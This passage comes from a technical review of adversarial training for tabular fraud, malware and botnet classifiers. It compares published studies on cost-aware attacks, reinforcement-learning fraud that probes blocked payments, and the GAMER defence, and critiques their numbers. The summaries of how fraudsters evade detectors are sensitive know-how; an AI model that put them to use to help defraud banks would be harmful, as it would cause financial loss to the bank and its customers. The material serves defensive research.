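The same group drew more cautious conclusions in later work. In their 2024 study of five network designs, Simonetto and colleagues say CAA's success against hardened networks depends on the design and dataset. In *TabularBench*, a larger benchmark, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) conclude that adversarial training alone does not fully protect the phishing and hospital models. They write that adversarial training improved accuracy under attack in every case, but their table of 25 combinations shows 18 increases, five decreases and two ties.

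Among the benchmark's ordinarily trained networks, robustness to unconstrained attacks also showed no relation to robustness to valid ones. This is compatible with the inequality, which sets only a lower bound on robustness to valid attacks. A network that fails against impossible changes may do well or badly against possible ones, so a team can't use the unconstrained test to choose between networks.

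### Botnets, text and malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues made the comparison missing from the 2023 preprint. They hardened some models on unrealistic examples and others on the same number of realistic ones, then tested both groups against a realistic attack.

| Task | No hardening | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (Neris dataset) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
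| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

On botnet traffic, none of the PGD examples obeyed the rules, yet training on them worked as well as training on valid records. It also lowered clean AUC less, to 97.3 compared with 96.6 after training on valid records. The researchers tested robustness only on botnet records and reported no false-positive rate, so some of the improvement could come from the classifier flagging more traffic of every kind.

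For text, the unrealistic attack misspelled words and the realistic one replaced them with synonyms. Training on misspellings gave partial protection against synonym replacement. For malware, training on unrealistic examples gave almost no protection against realistic attacks, even when the researchers increased the number of examples from 1,500 to 6,000.

For malware, one set of training examples didn't help either, even though it satisfied every rule the researchers had written. The model retrained on it scored 75.8%, slightly worse than with no hardening. Those examples existed only as rows of features, and a working program may not have been able to produce them. The examples that helped were made by altering actual programs.

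#### What separates the results

Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the unrealistic changes resembled the realistic ones. They compared the directions of the changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity was 0.88 to 0.97 on the botnet datasets and 0.39 on malware. On botnet traffic, both attacks also made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443.

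How far the attacks moved records also mattered. The researchers divided the length of each change by the distance from the original record to the nearest genuine record that the model already assigned to the attacker's target class. For malware, this ratio averaged 42.26 for the realistic attack and 0.02 for PGD. A few extreme programs may account for much of that gap, because the realistic attack's standard deviation is almost certainly 629, although the table prints that figure beside a mean of 0.02.

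For text, training on misspellings was not enough to protect against the synonym attack. The two attacks moved examples a similar distance and in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but the synonym attack reached a wider range of examples.

The type of model may also have contributed. The botnet detector was a neural network, trained throughout on PGD examples built against itself. The malware detector was a random forest, which the researchers retrained once on PGD examples built against a separate network. Those examples may have transferred poorly. A fraud team that tries to harden XGBoost with gradients from a neural network is in the same position. The forest could learn from one round of retraining, however, since retraining on the realistic examples raised its accuracy by 19 points.

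By analogy, training on impossible records is more likely to help against small shifts in a payment's amount or time than against a new card or device. None of the three tasks involved payments, so a fraud team would have to test this. It could build a few hundred altered frauds that are still valid records, measure whether PGD training improves detection of them, and compare their changes with the ones PGD makes. Dyrmishi and colleagues advise that if a small number of unrealistic examples brings no improvement, generating more will not help.

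### Training against what a fraudster can afford

In their study of cost and utility, Kireev and colleagues also train on impossible records, but they choose the training set so that it covers the possible ones. Their attacker solves

max_{x′} L(θ, x′, y) subject to c(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where x′ must be a valid record, c is the cost of turning x into x′, and ε is now a sum of money. For the IEEE-CIS payments, the researchers assume that changing the device type costs $0.10, the email domain $0.20 and the card type $20. A budget of $1 therefore covers the first two changes, and $20.30 covers all three.

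#### The search attack

To test trained models, the researchers treat every valid record as a point on a graph and link records that differ in one feature. From each point, a greedy search chooses the change that lowers the fraud score most per dollar. Suppose a new email domain costs $0.20 and lowers the score by 0.06, while a new card costs $20 and lowers it by 0.30. The search changes the email domain first, even though the card has a larger effect, because the domain lowers the score by 0.30 per dollar and the card by only 0.015.

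A greedy search can miss cheaper attacks, so Kireev and colleagues compared it with an exhaustive one. The greedy search's records that fooled TabNet cost 3% more on average than the cheapest possible ones. Across all three model types tested, the average excess was 80%, but the median was zero, and a few records cost more than 100 times the minimum. The greedy search also succeeded more often, and at lower cost, than a version of PGD adapted to the same prices.

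#### The relaxation used in training

Training uses the faster PGD approximation, in which a partial switch of category costs a proportionate share. This relaxed cost c̄ never exceeds the real one:

c̄(x, x′) ≤ c(x, x′) for every valid x′.

Every record that the fraudster can afford therefore stays inside the training set, and the inequality applies if training succeeds.

A real fraudster with a budget of $1, $3 or $10 can change only the email domain and device. Training with partial switches also allows 5%, 15% or 50% of a card switch at those budgets. Assuming a larger budget can therefore make the model rely less on card type without protecting it from any additional real attack.

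#### Results on IEEE-CIS payments

Kireev and colleagues compared their defence with two simple alternatives. An undefended network was 75.5% accurate on unaltered records. A network with all three changeable fields masked was 68.5% accurate, and changes to those fields could not affect its output. A useful defence has to be more accurate than the masked network and more robust than the undefended one, so the most accuracy it could preserve was the seven-point gap between them.

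The search could turn nearly every test record into a successful attack on the undefended TabNet, with an average profit of up to $125. After TabNet was trained with a cost limit, attacks had substantial success only when the fraudster spent more than the assumed budget.

Training against a fraudster with a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that masking the three fields was the better choice. This makes sense because a fraudster with $30 can set all three freely, which leaves a robust model little to learn from them.

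Profit-based training sets the attack budget by the value of each payment. Attacks on the resulting models succeeded only when the fraudster would accept less profit than was assumed in training. At the same accuracy, these models left profit-seeking fraudsters with less profit than models trained with a fixed budget did.

### Who sets the prices?

The defender has to specify which fields a fraudster can change, the cost of each change, the fraudster's budget and the value of a successful fraud. Kireev and colleagues based the card price on darknet listings, while Feedzai's researchers interviewed fraud experts. The estimates don't have to be exact. If real costs are at least as high as assumed, a fraudster with the assumed budget can reach only records that the training set covers.

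Overestimating a cost is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose a bank assumes that a new card costs $20 and that fraudsters will spend $15. The training attack can then move a record at most three-quarters of the way to another card. If the price falls to $10, a fraudster can make the full switch, which the training didn't cover. Underestimating the price avoids this gap but reduces accuracy, and the resulting model may be worse than one that masks the field.

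A defence can also fail because its designers assume the wrong motive. On Home Credit's home-loan applications, training against attackers with a fixed budget gave little protection against applicants who adjusted their spending to the size of the loan, and at one setting it increased their profit. Profit-based training helped against both kinds of attacker, so Kireev and colleagues recommend it when the motive is unknown. Even when they assumed applicants would demand a profit of at least $1 million, it cut the attack success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy.

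Profit-based training was less predictable when the researchers let fraudsters change the payment amount, and therefore their gain. It still worked better than having no defence, but training for stricter profit limits no longer consistently made models more robust.

Kireev and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it depends on these estimates. They also left out features that depend on one another, so their results do not cover cases where a fraudster's change to one payment also changes the card's 24-hour spending.

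## Do the gains hold against fraudsters who adapt?

Fraudsters rarely have access to a model's gradients, so they adapt by making payments to see which ones the bank blocks, copying their victims' spending habits, or faking whichever details are easiest to fake. Adversarial training helps against these tactics only if the resulting records are similar to those used in training, and researchers have seldom checked whether they are. Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2026) write that work on adversarial attacks has largely ignored card fraud.

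*Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on this question because it tests adversarial training on payments from a period when real fraudsters were falsifying features. It cites *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) for the observation that falsifying a feature takes a fraudster money or time.

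### Copying a customer's habits

Many fraud detectors look for departures from a customer's usual behaviour, so a fraudster can try to imitate that behaviour. In *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system* (2018), Carminati, Polino and colleagues built a tool that disguises frauds this way and confirmed on data from one of Italy's largest banks that the attack was feasible. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues measured how much money such a fraudster could steal.

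The researchers used online transfers from 2012–13 and 2014–15, with more than 50,000 customers in each period. The data contained no frauds, so they added synthetic ones, about 1% of the total, to train the detectors. Their simulated fraudster has access to a customer's account, reads the past month of transfers and sends money to an accomplice. The fraudster can freely choose only the amount and the time. A surrogate random forest, trained on other transfers, scores each planned transfer, and the fraudster sends only those the forest classifies as legitimate. The researchers then compute the engineered features from the customer's full history, so this fraudster could produce every record in the test.

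In the version where the fraudster knows least, they build the surrogate from the 2012–13 transfers without knowing the bank's model, features or training data. The bank trains its detectors on the later period and flags the highest-scoring 1% of transfers, roughly as many as its analysts can check. The table covers a plan to make 20 transfers of €2,500 from each of 80 customers.

| Detector | Recall on ordinary synthetic frauds | Evasion rate | Customers for whom the bank noticed the attack | Money stolen |
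|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2% | 63% | 93% | €0.65 million |
| XGBoost | 93.6% | 80% | 69% | €1.27 million |
| Random forest with analysts' feedback | 89.7% | 54% | 100% | €0.34 million |
| Neural network | 86.7% | 85% | 44% | €1.59 million |
| Logistic regression | 46.2% | 100% | 0% | €2.33 million |
| Banksealer, a system in use at the bank | 11.5% | 95% | 6% | €2.14 million |

The evasion rate understates how well the better detectors worked. The surrogate accepted 58.5% of the planned transfers, worth about €2.34 million. The random forest let through 28% of that sum, although its evasion rate was 63%. The evasion rate averages over customers, so a customer with one fraudulent transfer counts as much as one with 20. The forest probably caught most of the transfers from customers robbed repeatedly, because each extra transfer raises the counts and totals it uses as features.

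Short of full knowledge, knowing more about the bank helped the fraudster surprisingly little. With the bank's own training data, the evasion rate against the random forest was 45%, lower than with the old data. With full knowledge, the evasion rate was 100% against every detector, but only because the experiment let the fraudster check each transfer against the bank's actual model before sending it.

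None of the six detectors had adversarial training, so the study doesn't measure how much it would help. It does show that detectors trained this way may miss transfers designed from scratch. Gradient-sign training starts from a known fraud and changes each feature by at most ε, but a fraudster who chooses the amount and time to suit the victim may create a transfer far from any fraud in the training data.

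### Learning from blocked payments

A fraudster without the customer's history can learn by trial and error. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, modelled this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that bring a reward. They divide a payment into features that the fraudster controls, knows or doesn't know:

x = ⟨x_c, x_k, x_u⟩.

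The payment amount is part of x_c, fixed details of the card are part of x_k, and the history of earlier payments is part of x_u. The program receives x_k, chooses x_c, and submits the payment. Its reward is 1 if the bank accepts the payment and 0 if the bank blocks it. A small neural network takes x_k as input and outputs the means and correlations of a normal distribution, from which the program draws the next values of x_c. After each payment, the program adjusts the network to make rewarded choices more likely.

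Every query to a fraud classifier is a real fraud attempt, and a fraudster may lose the card if the attempt is blocked, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can usually query it many times before submitting the final image. The researchers therefore counted early failures when they measured the share of attempts that succeeded.

The attacks targeted a random forest and a neural network, both trained in the ordinary way on balanced data. A separate rule rejected any payment with a feature value in the most extreme 10% for that feature. For comparison, a simple imitation attack drew values for the features a fraudster can control from distributions fitted to genuine payments. The table gives the share of attempts that each detector accepted.

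| Data and what the fraudster controls | Detector | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best imitation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated payments, every feature | Forest | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| | Network | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Simulated payments, with customer and terminal history unknown | Forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| | Network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| European cards, a quarter of features | Forest | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
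| | Network | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

The second pair of rows is closest to real card fraud. Without an attack, the forest missed 18% of frauds in the simulated data and the network missed 19%. Under attack, the forest missed 28% and the network missed 97%. The fraudster could not see or change the history, and this protected the forest but not the network.

The attack would also cost more against the forest than against the network. Over 4,000 attempts, the forest blocked about 2,880 payments and accepted 1,120. If each blocked payment cost the fraudster a $20 card, the price that Kireev and colleagues assumed, each accepted payment would cost about $51 in lost cards, compared with about 60 cents against the network.

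Lunghi and colleagues did not test adversarial training, but their results are still relevant because gradient-sign training applies directly to networks and not to forests. On these simulated payments, adversarial training would have to remove most of the network's losses under attack for the network to match an ordinary forest.

The European card results are less informative about real fraud, because the researchers chose at random which anonymised components the fraudster controlled. The detectors also did not learn during the attack. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) points out that most attacks target static systems, whereas many real systems run on streaming data. A bank that retrained its model during the 4,000 attempts might invalidate what the program had learned, although Lunghi and colleagues suspect that retraining may be too slow to stop a fast attack.

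### Making falsification unprofitable

Tan and colleagues compared adversarial training with their own defence, GAMER. GAMER randomly leaves out features, so a fraudster who pays to falsify one can't be sure the detector will use it.

Suppose it costs C_i to falsify feature i, and doing so gains the fraudster ΔU_i if the detector uses that feature. If the detector uses it with probability p_i, the expected gain is p_iΔU_i. The researchers choose the probability that makes this gain equal to the cost:

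p_i = min(1, C_i / ΔU_i).

The classifier always uses a feature if falsifying it costs the fraudster more than it returns. If falsifying a feature costs $10 and returns $40, the classifier uses that feature a quarter of the time, so the fraudster breaks even on average.

#### A small game

In an example with one feature, a fraudster gains $50 by evading detection and pays $4 to falsify the feature. The detector can use the feature or rely on other information, in which case it misses 25% of frauds. The entries are the fraudster's average profits.

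| | Fraudster falsifies | Fraudster doesn't falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Detector ignores the feature | $8.50 | $12.50 |
| Detector uses the feature | $14.80 | $10.36 |

A detector that always uses the feature gives the fraudster $14.80. Retraining it on falsified records lowers this only to $14.41, because falsified frauds and honest payments overlap heavily and no single cutoff separates them well. If the detector uses the feature 47% of the time, the fraudster earns about $11.48 with or without falsifying. (Tan and colleagues print 45% and $11.34, but the two choices don't pay the same at that probability.)

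Randomness accounts for only part of the improvement. Ignoring the feature would limit the fraudster to $12.50, which achieves about 70% of the reduction from $14.80 to $11.48. Most of the gain in this example therefore depends on having other information that detects fraud nearly as well.

#### Two models

GAMER combines Completer, an ordinary model that uses every feature, with Selector, a model trained and run on randomly masked records. If Completer flags a payment, GAMER flags it too. Otherwise, GAMER compares the two models' fraud probabilities. A large difference suggests falsification, so GAMER uses Selector's prediction; otherwise it uses Completer's.

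The threshold for a large difference comes from the training data. At Tan and colleagues' example level of 5%, Selector would determine the result for about one in twenty ordinary payments. GAMER can therefore only add to Completer's alerts. A fair comparison would hold the number of alerts constant, but the researchers report AUC and F1 instead.

### The simulated attacks

The first experiments used the European card data and IEEE-CIS. Tan and colleagues gave every feature a random cost between 1 and 31, limited the total an attacker could spend, and repeated each experiment 30 times with new costs. The attack still follows the model's gradients, even with these economic limits. The networks had two hidden layers, and adversarial training used four kinds of altered record, including one from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that makes the model misclassify a record.

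The table gives results at the highest attack cost on each dataset, 500 for the European cards and 100 for IEEE-CIS.

| Training | European cards: AUC | F1 | IEEE-CIS: AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.661 | 0.283 | 0.606 | 0.419 |
| FGSM | 0.841 | 0.832 | 0.549 | 0.464 |
| PGD | 0.831 | 0.696 | 0.725 | 0.565 |
| TRADES | 0.803 | 0.704 | 0.684 | 0.562 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.765 | 0.734 | 0.781 | 0.542 |
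| GAMER | 0.916 | 0.869 | 0.821 | 0.672 |

FGSM training was the best of the adversarial training methods on the European card data and the worst on IEEE-CIS, where the FGSM-trained network ranked payments less accurately than the undefended network. Its F1 on IEEE-CIS was still slightly higher than the undefended network's, perhaps only because it flagged more payments.

Adversarial training often made the classifier perform worse against weaker attacks. At an attack cost of 20 on IEEE-CIS, the ordinary network had an AUC of 0.908, compared with 0.761 after PGD training and 0.602 after FGSM training. PGD training became worthwhile only at a cost of 80 or more, so a bank would need to expect fairly strong attacks to benefit from it.

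#### Stronger attacks on IEEE-CIS

The researchers also ran two attacks that ignore cost: Square Attack and AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks. The table gives F1.

| Training | No attack | AutoAttack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.830 | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| FGSM | 0.523 | 0.032 | 0.037 |
| PGD | 0.601 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| TRADES | 0.592 | 0.475 | 0.480 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.609 | 0.374 | 0.414 |
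| GAMER | 0.801 | 0.636 | 0.731 |

FGSM training reduced the clean F1 by more than a third and gave no protection. Catastrophic overfitting would explain this, but Tan and colleagues don't report the network's F1 under FGSM attack, which would help confirm it.

The network trained with PGD also resisted AutoAttack and the gradient-free Square Attack, so masked gradients probably don't explain its robustness. But its clean F1 fell from 0.830 to 0.601, and PGD training took 7.8 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 1.7 times for FGSM and 1.1 times for the Selector method.

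#### The costs cancel out

The attack behind the first table doesn't do what its name, "cost-aware", suggests. At each step, the printed algorithm spends money on every feature in proportion to its cost. It then divides the amount spent on a feature by that same cost to find how far the feature moves. The individual costs cancel, and with a total budget B every feature can move by at most

B / Σⱼ Cⱼ.

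The attack therefore moves a feature that is hard to change just as far as an easy one. Unless the code differs from the printed algorithm, this is an ordinary gradient-sign attack with many small steps, and it can't test how well a model performs against fraudsters who prefer easy changes.

The formula also gives the size of the attacks. At an average cost of about 16 per feature, the total is roughly 480 for the 30 European card features and 2,770 for the 173 IEEE-CIS features. The strongest attack could therefore move each feature by about 1.04 on the European cards but only 0.036 on IEEE-CIS, in the units of the scaled data.

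All the adversarially trained networks used a radius of 50/255, or about 0.196. Fractions of 255 suit images, whose pixels take 256 values, but have no special meaning for payments. Tan and colleagues say this radius performed best in their experiments. On IEEE-CIS, however, it was more than five times the size of the strongest cost-limited attack. Training against changes larger than any this attack made lowered the networks' clean performance, and a smaller radius might have worked better.

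On the European card data, FGSM training raised AUC by 0.18 even under the strongest attack, which used about five times the training radius. That is a better sign that the gains carry over than a test inside the radius would have been. But the attack moved every anonymised component in a gradient-sign direction, so it was a larger version of the training attack rather than a different tactic.

GAMER also had an advantage because the researchers gave it the attacker's actual costs and set its probabilities separately for each budget, while the other networks kept one radius throughout. When they gave GAMER costs that were wrong by up to 300%, its average F1 fell by only 6.5%. They interpret this as robustness to bad estimates, but such a small drop would also be unsurprising if individual costs made no difference to the attack.

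#### Did the software clip the data?

Tan and colleagues generated the training examples with a software library for attacks on image models. Kim (2020) warns in the library's technical report, *Torchattacks*, that all inputs should lie between 0 and 1. The library's current FGSM code sets any altered value below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1.

The researchers say they standardised their data and that this typically puts values between 0 and 1. But standardised values below the mean are negative, so clipping the data to that range would change it far more than the attack does.

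The three-feature payment from earlier shows the effect. With ε = 0.196, FGSM should make small changes and leave the fraud probability at 0.74.

| | Original | FGSM | FGSM with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 1.8 | 1.60 | 1.0 |
| Hour | −0.5 | −0.30 | 0.0 |
| 24-hour count | 2.0 | 1.80 | 1.0 |
| Fraud probability | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

After clipping, the amount has moved by 0.8 and the count by 1.0, several times the intended limit. A network trained on such records would learn from payments clipped to between 0 and 1, then have to classify normal ones, which often lie outside that range. This could explain some of the performance the hardened networks lost on clean data, and it would make adversarial training look worse than it is.

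It is unknown whether clipping happened, because Tan and colleagues may have adapted the library (version 3.5.1) or scaled their data differently. Scaling every column to run from 0 to 1 would avoid clipping but make the radius very large for some columns. V1 in the European data has extreme low values, so 0.196 of its range would be more than five standard deviations. Publishing the smallest and largest values of the scaled and altered records would show whether clipping happened.

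#### An attack built for the randomness

Random masks can make a model look more robust than it is. The gradient under one mask is zero for every hidden feature, and the next mask may hide different ones. An attack that uses only one random mask at each step can therefore fail to find an obvious weakness in the model's average behavior across masks.

The standard way to attack a model whose output varies from one run to the next is to average the gradient over many random draws before each step. Kim's report describes one such attack, called EOT+PGD. Tan and colleagues don't report testing GAMER against this kind of attack, or against one that targets Completer and Selector together while keeping their predictions close enough to pass the comparison. GAMER's F1 of 0.636 under AutoAttack is therefore provisional.

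Randomness also gives a persistent fraudster more chances. Suppose a falsified payment gets past 30% of the random masks. If the detector draws a new mask each time, a fraudster who submits the payment three times has about a 66% chance of getting it through at least once. Blocking the account after the first failure would make these retries harder, as it does for the trial payments in *FRAUD-RLA*.

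### A real wave of falsified payments

The most valuable test used payments between businesses at a large online payment company. The company handled about 110,000 of these payments a day, of which 200 to 300 drew customer complaints. The researchers treated the payments that drew complaints as frauds. Each payment had 302 features.

They trained their models on payments from 7 October to 26 November 2022 and tested them on those from 28 November 2022 to 28 January 2023. In January, attacks on the company increased sharply and doubled its rate of losses. Its risk department concluded that fraudsters had found flaws in the detection system and were falsifying payments to exploit them. Unlike a simulated attack, this wave contained only records that fraudsters could submit.

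| Training | TabNet: AUC | F1 | LightGBM: AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.751 | 0.550 | 0.780 | 0.534 |
| FGSM | 0.554 | 0.516 | – | – |
| PGD | 0.650 | 0.544 | – | – |
| TRADES | 0.594 | 0.537 | – | – |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.756 | 0.583 | – | – |
| GAMER | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.808 | 0.666 |

After FGSM training, TabNet ranked payments little better than chance. PGD training also made it substantially worse. Only Carlini–Wagner training improved on the ordinary network, raising AUC by 0.005. Gradient-sign training would have been a bad defence for a bank to choose in November 2022, judging by the results over the following two months.

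We can't tell from the table whether that training failed against the falsified payments. The test period includes 34 days before the January wave and 28 days during it, and the scores for adversarial training combine the two. An adversarially trained network could have done very badly in December and fairly well against January's attacks. Tan and colleagues publish daily scores for GAMER and its two components, which show Completer's F1 falling in January while GAMER and Selector held up better. The same daily scores for the FGSM- and PGD-trained networks would show how much the training hurt detection of ordinary fraud and whether it helped against falsified payments.

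The doubts about the radius and clipping apply here too, because the researchers again used 50/255. They also developed GAMER, the competing method, so they had more reason to tune it than its rivals. These doubts don't make the AUC of 0.554 wrong, but a team that specialised in adversarial training might have obtained a higher one.

#### What the F1 scores can support

The F1 scores need particular caution. At the company's natural fraud rate of about 0.2%, an F1 of 0.516 would require the FGSM-trained network to rank at least 35% of the frauds above nearly every legitimate payment. Because its AUC is only 0.554, the remaining frauds would then have to rank below most legitimate payments, which is unlikely.

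A test set with a much higher share of frauds would fit the scores better. The researchers trained on two legitimate payments for every fraud but don't say whether they tested at the same ratio. If they did, flagging every payment would give an F1 of 0.5. The ordinary network's 0.550 and the PGD-trained network's 0.544 would be close to that useless result, and none of the F1 scores would measure performance on live payments.

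According to the abstract, GAMER outperforms traditional robustness techniques and raises F1 by 67.5% on average. The 67.5% is the gain over Completer, GAMER's own undefended component. Over the whole test, GAMER's F1 with LightGBM was 24.7% higher than the ordinary model's. The 67.5% may be an average of daily percentage gains, and that average would rise steeply if Completer's score was very low on some days in January.

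#### The experts' costs

For this test, the company's security experts sorted the features into three groups and estimated what it would cost to falsify a typical feature in each. They expressed the costs relative to a $100 profit from evading detection.

| Group | Cost of falsifying | Probability if each feature gains $100 | Probability that GAMER used |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cost | $81.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
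| Medium cost | $72.25 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Low cost | $42.25 | 0.42 | 0.65 |

GAMER's probabilities are the square roots of those that the $100 profit implies. They match an approximation from the simulated experiments, in which the gain from falsifying a feature is the square root of the total profit times the cost, giving gains of $90, $85 and $65. If a low-cost feature were worth the full $100, falsifying it would cost $42.25 and return $65 on average, so fraudsters would not be deterred as promised.

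Tan and colleagues report that deploying GAMER raised fraudsters' estimated costs by about 20% and reduced daily attack attempts by 10–20%. They add that attackers moved to other payment platforms, which benefits the company even if total fraud stays the same. They don't say how they separated GAMER's effect from that of other changes at the company, or whether the remaining fraudsters found ways around it.

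## Do the gains carry over to a different set of features?

Fraud teams often change their features, for example by adding a device signal, dropping a column that a supplier no longer provides, or replacing the amount with its logarithm. Saying that a robustness gain "carries over" can mean that the same training recipe works on another dataset, that a hardened model stays robust after its features change, or that robustness transfers to another type of model.

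There is no reason to expect any of the gains to carry over by default. Adversarial training lowers the worst-case loss over a set of permitted changes to the input. Developers define that set column by column, in units that depend on the scaling, so adding a column or changing the scale changes the set.

Direct evidence is scarcest on what happens when the features change. Melo, Tan, Zeng, Kireev and their colleagues each tested their fraud models on the same features they had used for adversarial training. The reasons not to assume that the gains carry over therefore come from comparisons across datasets and from how the training works.

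### Epsilon in money and hours

Developers usually set ε in standard deviations, so its real size depends on how they scale each column. In the European card data, an ε of 0.1 allows the amount to change by about 25 and the time by 4,749 seconds, or 1.3 hours.

Taking the logarithm of the amount changes what the same ε permits. If the amounts roughly follow a lognormal distribution, their mean of 88.35 and standard deviation of 250.12 imply that the logarithm has a standard deviation of

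√ln(1 + (250.12 / 88.35)²) ≈ 1.48.

An ε of 0.1 then lets the attacker multiply or divide the amount by e^0.148, or about 1.16. This is approximate and ignores payments of zero.

| Original payment | Lowest amount, ε = 0.1 on the raw scale | Lowest amount, ε = 0.1 on the log scale |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −5 | 17 |
| 100 | 75 | 86 |
| 500 | 475 | 431 |
| 2,000 | 1,975 | 1,724 |

On the raw scale, the training covers impossible cuts to small payments but only a 1.25% cut to a payment of 2,000. On the log scale, it covers a cut of about 14% to any payment. A team that switches to logarithms and keeps ε at 0.1 also changes the attack it defends against, perhaps without noticing.

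The same happens with time. Time in the dataset is measured in seconds from the first payment, which is little use for scoring new payments, so a team would probably use the hour of day instead. If payments were spread evenly over 24 hours, the standard deviation would be 24/√12, or 6.9 hours, and an ε of 0.1 would allow a shift of 42 minutes.

Rescaling a column does no harm if the team adjusts the finished model to match. A logistic regression with a weight of 0.9 per standard deviation of the amount makes the same decisions with a weight of 0.0036 per unit of currency. Retraining on the new scale with the old ε causes the problem. The team can avoid it by setting the perturbation budget in real units and recalculating ε for each column whenever the scaling changes.

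### Adding and removing columns

A uniform budget allows more total change with each new column. With ε = 0.1, that total, which He and colleagues call sensitivity, is at most 0.3 standard deviations on three columns and 3.0 on 30.

The three-feature logistic regression shows how one new column can undo a model's robustness. The example fraud has a raw score of 1.52, which falls to 0.32 under the worst change with ε = 0.5. Suppose the team adds a feature with a weight of 0.8 and keeps the other weights unchanged.

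| New feature | The fraud's standardised value | Score before attack | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.52 | 0.32 |
| Mutable | 0 | 1.52 | −0.08 |
| Mutable | 1 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| Fixed | 1 | 2.32 | 1.12 |

If the fraud's value on a mutable feature is average, the feature adds nothing to the original score but gives the attacker another way to lower it. With this feature added, the fraud evades the model at a threshold of 0.5. A mutable feature improves the worst-case score only if the fraud's value is more than ε above the mean. An attack doesn't reduce the contribution of a fixed feature.

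Removing a fixed feature can be just as damaging. Suppose the fraudster can change only the amount and hour, so the worst-case score is 0.87. If the team loses the 24-hour count and retrains, the model has to rely on the two remaining features. Doubling their weights and setting the bias to −2.12 would keep the original score at 1.52, but the worst-case score would fall to 0.22.

The overlap between mutable and predictive features grew when the count disappeared, with the mutable features' share of the total absolute weight rising from 54% to 100%. The same overlap explains why freezing columns had such different effects on loans and IEEE-CIS payments in Zeng and colleagues' tests.

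To test this directly, a team could adversarially train a fraud model, change one group of columns, and attack the new version with the same budget of money and time. The team would also need to retrain an ordinary model on the new columns, because a useful new feature can raise the score under attack even without adversarial training.

### One recipe on five datasets

*TabularBench* is the broadest comparison across feature sets. Simonetto and colleagues trained more than 200 neural networks on five tasks, none of which was card fraud.

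| Task | Records | Features | Rules | Class split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet detection | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | 99.3 / 0.7 |
| Credit scoring (Lending Club) | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 | 80 / 20 |
| Malware detection | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 | 45.5 / 54.5 |
| Phishing detection | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | 50 / 50 |
| Survival in intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 31 | 91.4 / 8.6 |

The five network designs handle features differently. TabTransformer uses attention to relate categorical features to one another, and TabNet selects features in a sequence of steps. RLN learns how strongly to regularize its weights, STG learns gates that switch features on or off, and VIME first trains on records without their labels.

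Simonetto and colleagues trained each design with and without adversarial examples, and with and without synthetic records. Five of their six sources of synthetic records were generative models: WGAN, TableGAN, CTGAN, TVAE and GOGGLE. The sixth, Cutmix, combines half the features of one record with half the features of another from the same class. Each batch held equal numbers of real and synthetic records, and adversarial training altered half of the real records and half of the synthetic ones.

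The researchers attacked the networks with CAA, allowing a total change of length 0.5. The table gives the share of the critical class, such as phishing sites or bad loans, that each network caught under attack, before and after adversarial training without synthetic records.

| Network | Botnet | Loans | Phishing | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 → 95.3% | 7.9 → 70.3% | 8.9 → 56.7% | 45.9 → 65.1% |
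| RLN | 94.1 → 97.1% | 0.0 → 63.0% | 10.8 → 56.2% | 60.9 → 66.6% |
| VIME | 40.8 → 94.0% | 2.4 → 10.4% | 49.5 → 69.8% | 50.3 → 52.1% |
| STG | 95.3 → 95.1% | 53.6 → 12.1% | 58.0 → 90.0% | 63.8 → 45.2% |
| TabNet | 0.0 → 0.2% | 0.4 → 0.0% | 11.0 → 91.8% | 5.3 → 58.4% |

*TabularBench* lists STG's hospital score before hardening as 50.3% in its summary table but 63.8% in its detailed results. On malware, every network caught at least 92% with or without adversarial training, so that task provides little evidence about the defence.

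The same recipe produced the best phishing score with TabNet and the worst loan score. STG gained 32 points on phishing and lost more than 41 on loans. A team that chose a hardened design based on the phishing results would have chosen one of the two worst for loans.

#### False alarms behind the rankings

Some of the high scores come from networks that flag too many cases. The reported accuracy and recall imply that hardening raised the share of legitimate sites flagged from about 5% to 59% for TabNet and from 9% to 22% for STG. The other three networks stayed below 9%, so their smaller gains on phishing are more useful than the ranking suggests. On the hospital data, the hardened TabNet flagged nearly every patient.

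The two large gains on loans came with different increases in false positives. TabTransformer's false-positive rate rose from about 38% to 45%, and its AUC slipped from 0.717 to 0.711, so its higher detection rate on unaltered bad loans came from flagging more loans. RLN's false-positive rate rose only from 37% to 39%, a small increase for catching 63% of attacked bad loans instead of none.

#### Synthetic records

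The best source of synthetic records also depended on the dataset. The table gives the share that the adversarially trained RLN caught under attack.

| Synthetic records | Loans | Phishing | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 56.2% | 66.6% |
| CTGAN | 54.3% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Cutmix | 47.0% | 60.8% | 59.9% |
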